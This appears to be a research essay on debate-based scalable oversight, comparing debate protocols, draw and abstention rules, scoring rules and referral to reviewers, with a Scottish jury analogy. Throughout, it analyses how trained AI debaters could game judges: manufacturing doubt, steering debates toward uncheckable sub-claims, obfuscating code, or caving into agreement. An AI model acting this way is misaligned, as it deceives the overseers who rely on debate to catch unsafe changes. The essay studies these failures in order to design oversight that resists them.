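The critic needs to know how the argument fits together, but not where the flaw is. This helps an honest critic who can tell that something is wrong but not what. It also leaves much less room for vague doubt, because "this argument has too many ways to fail" becomes a claim that can be checked by calculation, and it is false if the argument is robust.

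In the earlier example, the proposer says that two thirds of papers support a claim when at most half do. An entry picked at random from its list of supporting papers will be false at least a quarter of the time. If the judge can't tell whether a given paper is sound, the proposer has to break that question up too. With three levels of this kind, the chance of ending on a false sub-claim is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64.

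One run would therefore usually miss the error, but many runs would usually find it. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (63/64)^*n*, which falls to 1% after about 290 runs. Each run needs one ruling from the judge. If every level had 99 papers or sub-claims, checking the whole argument would take 970,299 rulings.

This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee applies to each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. An honest critic uses the same strategy against every proposer, whereas a good estimator may have to adapt to its proposer in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this consistency to make training more stable, but they report no experiments. A single debate would still be a poor basis for reward, because a proposer with a false claim could win 63 runs out of 64.

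### Can any protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for each particular argument, as long as nobody can see how the judge reaches a ruling. In general, *m* rulings can separate a sound argument from some flawed version of it by at most *m*/*ρ^d*. The limit of 20/1,024 for checking 20 leaves out of 1,024 is one case of this. With a sensitivity of *ρ* = 4 at each of *d* = 3 levels, a method that is right 99% of the time on both the sound and the flawed argument needs at least 63 rulings. The protocol uses 290 runs, less than five times that number.

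Beating this limit requires knowing something about the judge or the subject. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the critic, so nobody is rewarded for raising doubts. Instead, the proposer proves its answer to a checker through a series of questions. But as Li and colleagues describe it, the method works only if the answer would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgments behind it, or if those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgments are unlikely to follow such a pattern, so in practice this approach would also need robust arguments.

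### When 50 papers out of 99 are not enough

A proposer who truthfully says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim loses under the sensitivity protocol. An error in any one of those 50 would overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 50, and the critic can win by pointing this out. The critic doesn't have to show that any paper is wrong, because the protocol defaults against fragile arguments.

The developer sets the strength of this default by choosing the highest sensitivity it will allow:

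| Highest sensitivity allowed | Supporting papers needed, out of 99 | Runs for 99% detection at three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | About 120 |
| 4 | 66 | About 290 |
| 6 | 59 | About 990 |
| 10 | 55 | About 4,600 |
| 50 | 50 | About 576,000 |

With a limit of 4, a true claim supported by 65 papers loses. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust conclusions that are so sensitive to fuzzy human judgments. I accept that for a review of the medical literature, where a few studies usually turn out to be flawed. I find it harder to accept for a mathematical proof, in which every step is necessary, or for a safety argument with 100 necessary parts, which has a sensitivity of 100 no matter how well engineers have checked each part.

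Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and use debate for the rest. For the payment software, a formal proof might show that the lock's code meets its specification, leaving the debaters to argue about whether next month's traffic will resemble last month's.

Both protocols also need a fixed rule for what the sub-claims imply about the claim above them. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on this rule from the start and that people can easily check each use of it. If the rule can't be used to confirm that a set of sub-claims supports the conclusion, the proposer loses, even if the inference is sound. A critic might therefore stop disputing whether the tests passed and instead argue, while the developer is choosing the rule, that passing them is weak evidence of safety.

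### An unclear sub-claim at the end

The proofs model the judge as a function that answers every final question yes or no, and they treat its answers as correct, but real judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected one true sub-claim in 100, an honest proposer would lose at least one of 290 runs about 95% of the time. The developer would then have to count losses instead of treating the first one as proof of an error. If the judge also wrongly accepted one false sub-claim in 100, a true claim would lose about three of the 290 runs and a false claim exposed at the minimum rate would lose about seven, so telling them apart reliably would take many more runs.

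Uncertainty is a bigger problem because it brings back the default verdict. Suppose 5% of the final sub-claims are like "the supplier's clocks will stay accurate under load", which the judge can neither confirm nor refute. If the judge rejects whatever it can't confirm, random picks make an honest proposer lose 5% of runs, about three times the 1.6% rate at which random picks might expose a false claim. A critic trained to win would learn to steer every debate towards these uncertain sub-claims instead of picking at random.

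A program could make the random pick instead of the critic, since the weights don't depend on anything only the critic knows. That would stop the steering, but the clocks would remain unclear. In prover-estimator debate, the proposer chooses where the debate goes, so the estimator can't steer. But the estimator can assign low probabilities to any sub-claims it expects the judge to reject as unclear, and the reward will score those probabilities as accurate. Reversing the default, so that the judge accepts unclear sub-claims, would give the proposer a reason to put the weak parts of its case in sub-claims that nobody can check.

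### Agreeing instead of winning

Another approach removes the reward for winning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that borrows from human mediation. Two AI advisers who have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

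Jiang and colleagues compared this with debate on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two advisers had answered correctly. In debate, neither adviser could change its answer. Averaged over 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
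| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the better adviser | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But the judge contributed very little to the higher score. When the advisers agreed, the judges accepted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases. The advisers failed to agree on only 12 questions, so the judge hardly ever received the isolated crux it was supposed to settle. In nearly all the remaining errors, both advisers had settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap".

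Some of the agreement also came from one adviser giving way. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, and more than a third of all its moves were from the right answer to the wrong one. Results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 depended on the judge. The weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger ones did about 3 points worse, possibly because a judge that can follow an argument learns something from hearing both sides defended to the end.

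An adviser in this protocol has no reason to manufacture doubt, because nobody rewards it for prolonging a disagreement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the advisers being broadly honest, and they did not train any models with it. If a developer rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their answer, and the judge accepted 99.5% of agreed answers, the advisers would learn to agree quickly, whether or not they were right.

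## Abstentions, draws and referral to a better judge

A judge who is allowed to answer "unresolved" no longer has to guess. But the developer still has to decide what each debater then earns and what happens to the payment software in the meantime. Suppose the software stays on hold while the question is open. The developer could pay the debaters in at least four ways:

| What "unresolved" means | Critic's reward | Proposer's reward |
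|---|---|---|
| A new label for the old default | 1 | 0 |
| A draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No reward | 0 | 0 |
| Referral | Depends on a later review | Depends on a later review |

If only the verdict's label changes, the company is still applying "hold unless shown safe", and the critic gains as much from confusion as before. Similarly, if an official inquiry in 1954 had called the evidence on smoking "unresolved", cigarettes would have stayed on sale.

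In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) recommends that one component produce the verdict and another decide whether the system should act on it. If the second component declines to act, somebody still has to decide whether to ask a person, look for more evidence or wait.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system whose AI adjudicator can uphold a challenge to a belief, uphold the reply, or call the exchange unresolved. If an unresolved challenge leaves the belief in place, the defender wins by default.

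### What should a draw pay?

Muddying pays a debater when *m*(*d* − *q*) > *k*, where *d* is its reward for an inconclusive debate, *q* its chance of winning a clear argument, *m* the chance that muddying works and *k* the cost. Take the earlier figures, with *m* at 0.4 and *k* at 0.05. The critic would win a clear argument 20% of the time if the change is safe and 90% of the time if it is unsafe. The table shows how much each debater gains or loses on average by muddying:

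| Reward for an inconclusive debate | Critic, safe change | Critic, unsafe change | Proposer, safe change | Proposer, unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1, proposer 0 | **+0.27** | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 each | **+0.07** | −0.21 | −0.17 | **+0.11** |
| 0 each | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.09 |

An even split cuts the critic's gain from attacking a safe change by about three quarters. But it gives the proposer of an unsafe change a reason to write code that nobody can follow, which the proposer didn't have under "hold unless shown safe". An even split helps whichever side expects to lose, and with a competent judge that is usually the side that is wrong.

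If neither debater is rewarded when a contest goes unresolved, neither gains by muddying the argument. But a debater who is certain to lose earns 0 whether it muddies or not, so if muddying carries no penalty, training gives it no reason to stop. An honest proposer who would have won every clear argument then wins only 60% of the time. For that proposer, the rule is no better than "hold unless shown safe", since an unanswerable doubt still takes away the whole reward, and it may learn to avoid difficult work. If the developer keeps whichever debaters score best relative to their opponents, spoiling the other side's case becomes an advantage again.

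### Paying by the judge's probability

The developer could avoid an "unresolved" category by setting the proposer's reward to the judge's credence that the change is safe, and the critic's reward to one minus that credence. Kenton and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded debaters by their share of eight votes.

Under a graded reward, the critic gains from raising even a small doubt. If the judge is 90% confident in the change, a doubt that the judge reads as 4 to 3 against it lowers that confidence to 0.871 and earns the critic about 0.03. Under a fixed threshold of 0.8, one such doubt would earn nothing by itself, but three would win the whole reward, compared with only about 0.11 under the graded reward. A small penalty for each doubt therefore works better with a graded reward, where a penalty of 0.05 would make none of the three worth raising.

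The same mild doubt earns a critic the most, about 0.07, when the judge is close to 50%. Critics would then focus on answers that are already in doubt, which may be what a developer wants.

Graded payment also helps when the judge knows how the critic behaves, because Bayes' rule implies that such a judge's credence can't move in a predictable direction on average. In the earlier example with 280 safe changes and 30 unsafe ones, a cleverly chosen stress test got 149 of the 310 changes held. Under graded payment, the critic would average 30/310, or about 0.10, whichever test it chose. This protection disappears if the judge stays fixed while the critic learns.

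### Scoring the debaters' own probabilities

Instead of the judge's probability, a developer can score the probabilities that the debaters themselves state, as Barnes and Christiano did to discourage exaggeration.

They used a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives a debater its best average score for stating the probability it really believes. The logarithmic score is one. If a debater says that an event has probability *r*, it scores ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. If the debater believes the probability is *p*, it expects an average of

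*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

which is highest when *r* = *p*. Saying something else lowers the average by

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance. In their example from earlier, saying 99.99% instead of 98% costs about 0.09 on average, although it looks better than the honest answer 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore trained debaters to maximise their expected score and not their chance of winning.

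This rule also penalises exaggerated doubt. If the critic believes there is a 10% chance that the lock expires early but says 50%, it scores about 0.37 lower on average than if it had said 10%. If each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, two debaters who both say 10% get 0 each. They can agree that the matter is uncertain, and neither gains by making it look more uncertain.

An honest debater can't always express doubt by giving each claim its own probability. They may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false, and giving each a 50% chance would suggest that both might be true. Barnes and Christiano solved this by making later answers conditional on earlier ones, so the debater gives the first claim 50%, and gives the second 0% if the first is true.

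Scoring rules are seriously limited in this setting because somebody has to find out what was true. If the judge's ruling is used in place of the truth, debaters score best by predicting the ruling. Suppose the judge rejects 60% of claims like the one about the lock only because they can't be checked. A critic who believes there is a 10% chance of a fault then scores best by reporting 60%.

Today's models also need training before their stated probabilities are very informative. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that AI debaters were overconfident about winning. This was clearest in debates between copies of the same model, where each side's chance of winning must be 50%.

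### When should a judge decline to answer?

The standard rule for when to abstain goes back to Chow's work on machines that read printed characters, which Xu dates to 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for abstaining. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the machine should abstain whenever *p* is less than 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

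The payment company assigns a loss of 1 to a needless delay and 4 to an unsafe release. If the judge assigns probability *p* to the change being safe, releasing it has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p*. If abstaining has a loss of 0.4, the judge should release when *p* is above 0.9, reject when it is below 0.4, and abstain in between.

A wide zone of abstention makes muddying easier. After the proposer's evidence about the lock and the tests, the odds that the change is safe are 28 to 3, a probability of just over 90%. To get a rejection, a critic would now have to bring the credence below 0.4, but a doubt with a ratio of just 1.04 would be enough for an abstention. A judge who follows Chow's rule may make fewer mistakes but raise *m* almost to 1, so the reward for an inconclusive debate matters more.

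The expected loss from abstaining also depends on who decides next. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when someone else takes over a declined case, the output of the whole system is what counts, and a fixed penalty for abstaining is only a special case. Suppose the judge is 80% confident that the change is safe, and that releasing and rejecting both have an expected loss of 0.8. Referring the case to a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, with a delay that adds 0.1, lowers the expected loss to 0.26. With the same delay, a reviewer who tosses a coin raises it to 0.9, so the judge should decide the case alone.

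### Do AI judges abstain when they should?

Chow's rule assumes that the judge knows how sure it is. Xu tested AI judges in a position close to that of a debate judge, who sees evidence on both sides. The judges read the evidence for 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had labelled the evidence for those claims as conflicting. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

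Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, still picked a side for 21.3% to 48.0% of these claims, even though their instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", said not to reduce such cases to a refutation, and gave three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four labels, the models picked a side for 59.3% to 64.4%.

Confidence thresholds did not solve the problem, because judges were often confident in the side they had picked. For example, an earlier panel of three models judged the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The panel read a general refutation and a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods, and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

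Xu asked the judges separately whether the evidence had two sides. Two models gave usable results, and each recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where it had picked a side. This suggests that some of the failures happen when a model notices the conflict but doesn't reflect it in its verdict. Nobody independently rechecked the dataset's labels, so the judges may have been right to pick a side in some cases.

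The models in this test abstained too little. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they should decline to answer, reports the same tendency. When models do abstain, they are usually right to, but they often answer questions that have no answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites evidence that smaller models sometimes also make the opposite mistake, abstaining when they have enough information.

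A debater benefits if the judge abstains either too rarely or too readily. When it abstains too rarely, its own leanings decide cases that should have gone unresolved. When it abstains too readily, a critic can get an abstention by raising very little doubt.

Developers can correct for a judge's unreliable confidence if they have enough cases with known answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had four small models judge answers to factual questions. They measured each judge's uncertainty by how evenly it split probability between "true" and "false", then used labelled examples to find how much uncertainty they could accept while keeping errors below a chosen rate. A judge whose uncertainty exceeded that limit searched the web and tried again, and abstained if it was still too uncertain.

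The average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of models and questions, partly because the judges decided few cases. With an error target of 20%, judges without web search decided between 0% and 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Search raised one judge's share from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. With a target of 5%, even with search, no judge decided more than 21% of cases. Badshah and colleagues marked the rest for human review, which they did not carry out.

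The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. Debate training breaks this condition, because the critic keeps changing its arguments in response to the judge. A limit that kept errors below 20% against an untrained critic might not do so a few hundred training steps later, so the developer would need fresh labelled debates throughout training.

A developer could instead use several judges and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a debate is inconclusive. This is practical only if the judges agree fairly often. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, so requiring unanimity would have left most of those debates unresolved.

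### What happened when AI debates allowed a third verdict

There is very little direct evidence on draws in debate training. Kenton and colleagues mention in one sentence that preliminary experiments "permitting draws or using frozen API critics" did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. They don't report what reward debaters received for a draw, who could declare one, how often draws occurred or what the debaters argued. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, which explains the result for frozen critics but not the one for draws.

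The draw rule may have failed because the judge declared draws so often that the debaters had little to learn from, because an even split taught the losing side to muddy the debate, or because the critic settled for draws instead of looking for errors. Without figures, the result doesn't show that all draw rules fail, but it is a reason to test one before relying on it.

In the MATH experiment, the judge chose among three verdicts, but having a third verdict did not prevent critics from learning to attack correct solutions. The researchers later wrote that they were unsure whether they had defined the three verdicts correctly, and suggested that changing the definitions might make spurious critiques less successful. They did not report a comparison with a two-way verdict.

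Elasky and colleagues had their judge mark each debater "correct" or "incorrect" and give a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00, so it did not have to name a winner. In one published debate about a programming problem, the judge marked both debaters incorrect with a confidence of 0.70. This format lets the judge reject two bad arguments, but a judge that can't tell which label is right still has to choose one, and can express its doubt only through a confidence of 0.50. Elasky and colleagues trained no debaters, so their study doesn't show how a critic would learn to exploit this.

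### Scotland's third verdict

For centuries, Scottish criminal juries could find a defendant guilty, not guilty or "not proven". The last two verdicts differed in wording but had the same legal effect.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* tested the effect of this option in 2018 with 969 people on 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a filmed rape or assault trial lasting about an hour, then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The researchers designed the evidence to be finely balanced. Half the juries could choose from all three verdicts, and the other half had only "guilty" and "not guilty".

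Of the 32 juries with three verdicts, 26 acquitted the defendant, 24 with "not proven" and two with "not guilty". Jurors tended to choose "not proven" when they thought the evidence fell short or couldn't decide between two accounts, and "not guilty" when they thought the defendant was innocent or a witness was lying. The extra verdict therefore gave information about the jurors' reasons that a plain acquittal would not have given.

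Individual jurors were also less likely to favour "guilty" when "not proven" was available, both before and after they deliberated. A defence lawyer trying to create doubt would therefore have benefited from the option, even though it had the same legal effect as "not guilty". Similarly, adding an "unresolved" verdict to AI debate could draw verdicts away from "safe" as well as from "unsafe". If the software stays on hold after an "unresolved" verdict, the critic benefits when a "safe" verdict is lost in this way.

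The number of guilty verdicts did not differ significantly between two-verdict and three-verdict juries, which is unsurprising with so few juries. The effect on individual jurors was significant in the assault trial but not in the rape trial taken alone. Because the trials were fictional, the study can't show which option led to more correct verdicts.

Jurors were also confused about what "not proven" meant. Some wrongly believed that the authorities could retry a defendant after "not proven" but not after "not guilty". An AI judge with an undefined third verdict could make similar mistakes, and a debater could encourage them.

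Scotland has since abolished the "not proven" verdict for new criminal trials from 1 January 2026. Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) quotes the justice secretary, Angela Constance, as saying that many people misunderstood the verdict and that it could stigmatise the accused. On the same date, the majority needed for a conviction rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. The mock-jury study had found the most support for convictions in juries of 15 with two verdicts and a simple majority, the system Scotland would have had if it had only removed "not proven".

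In the days before Scotland abolished the "not proven" verdict, the Law Society of Scotland still had significant concerns about the change (*Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*, 2025). In Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers oppose abolition of 'not proven' verdict*, one lawyer proposed a different reform, in which juries would say only "proven" or "not proven" and the court would record "guilty" or "not guilty". The jury would thus report its view of the evidence, and a fixed rule would determine the consequence. A developer could divide the work in the same way by asking the judge only for a credence and keeping the rules for reward and release out of the judge's instructions.

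### Sending unresolved debates to a better judge

Referral changes the incentive if a critic that wins by confusion may later lose before a judge who can find the truth. Suppose the company applies the rule "hold unless shown safe" and gives the critic a reward of 1 for an inconclusive debate. It picks a share *e* of these debates at random and sends them to a reviewer who is always right. A critic that loses at review gets −4.

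If the change is safe, the critic's average reward for leaving the debate unresolved is

*d* = (1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × (−4) = 1 − 5*e*

A critic with a 10% chance of winning a clear argument gains from muddying only while this is above 0.1, so it stops gaining once *e* exceeds 0.18. Without the penalty, a critic that loses at review gets 0, *d* is 1 − *e*, and the company would have to review more than 90% of unresolved debates. In general, with a penalty of *F*, the share has to exceed (1 − *q*)/(1 + *F*):

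| Penalty for losing at review | Reviews needed per 1,000 unresolved debates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 450 |
| 4 | 180 |
| 9 | 90 |

These numbers would be lower if muddying had any direct downside for the critic. The critic must also be unable to predict which debates the company will review, or it will learn to muddy only the others.

The developer should subtract the penalty from the critic's reward without adding it to the proposer's. If the reward stayed constant-sum, the proposer would get 5 whenever the critic got −4. A proposer with a 90% chance of winning a clear argument would then gain from leaving the debate unresolved once *e* exceeded 0.18, the same point at which the critic would stop gaining, so the incentive to muddy the debate would move from the critic to the proposer.

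The reviewer doesn't always have to be cleverer than the judge. The company can settle the doubt about the lock by running the software under heavy traffic. Barnes and Christiano handled ambiguous wording with a "question-definer", who understood physics no better than the judge. The question-definer ruled on what a problem meant without seeing the debate, so couldn't tell which meaning would help which side.

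### If the reviewer is unreliable

A fallible reviewer punishes some honest critics. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction, and consider only the debates that reach review with a penalty of 4:

| How often the reviewer is wrong | Critic's average reward, unfounded doubt | Critic's average reward, true doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −4 | 1 |
| 10% | −3.5 | 0.5 |
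| 20% | −3 | 0 |
| 30% | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin deters true doubts as much as manufactured ones. The number of unresolved debates would fall, so the scheme would appear to work. But if the company reviewed more than 40% of unresolved debates this way, a critic with a true doubt that it couldn't prove would do better to concede, and unsafe changes would go out unopposed.

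Asking a person to read the same transcript may not be enough. If people who read it were still wrong 40% of the time and the penalty were 4, a critic would lose 2 on average for raising an unfounded doubt and 1 for raising a true one. Experts would probably do better, but there are few of them, and debate is meant for questions that even experts can't easily check.

For some questions, no reliable review exists. An argument with one hidden flaw among 1,024 steps looks the same to a second reader as to the first. If nobody can settle such a debate, *e* is effectively 0, and a critic who benefits from the default verdict still gains from manufacturing doubt. A large penalty doesn't help, because nobody can tell when to apply it.

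The company may still be able to wait for better evidence. It could release the payment change to 1% of customers, see whether any payments go missing, and score the debaters' stated probabilities against the result. This works only when mistakes show up soon and do little harm.

The developer could also leave unresolved debates out of training. Neither debater would then earn a reward by confusing the judge, but the proposer would learn nothing from the questions that people find hardest to check. If the company has to either release the software or hold it, it still needs a default for that decision, even if neither debater is rewarded.
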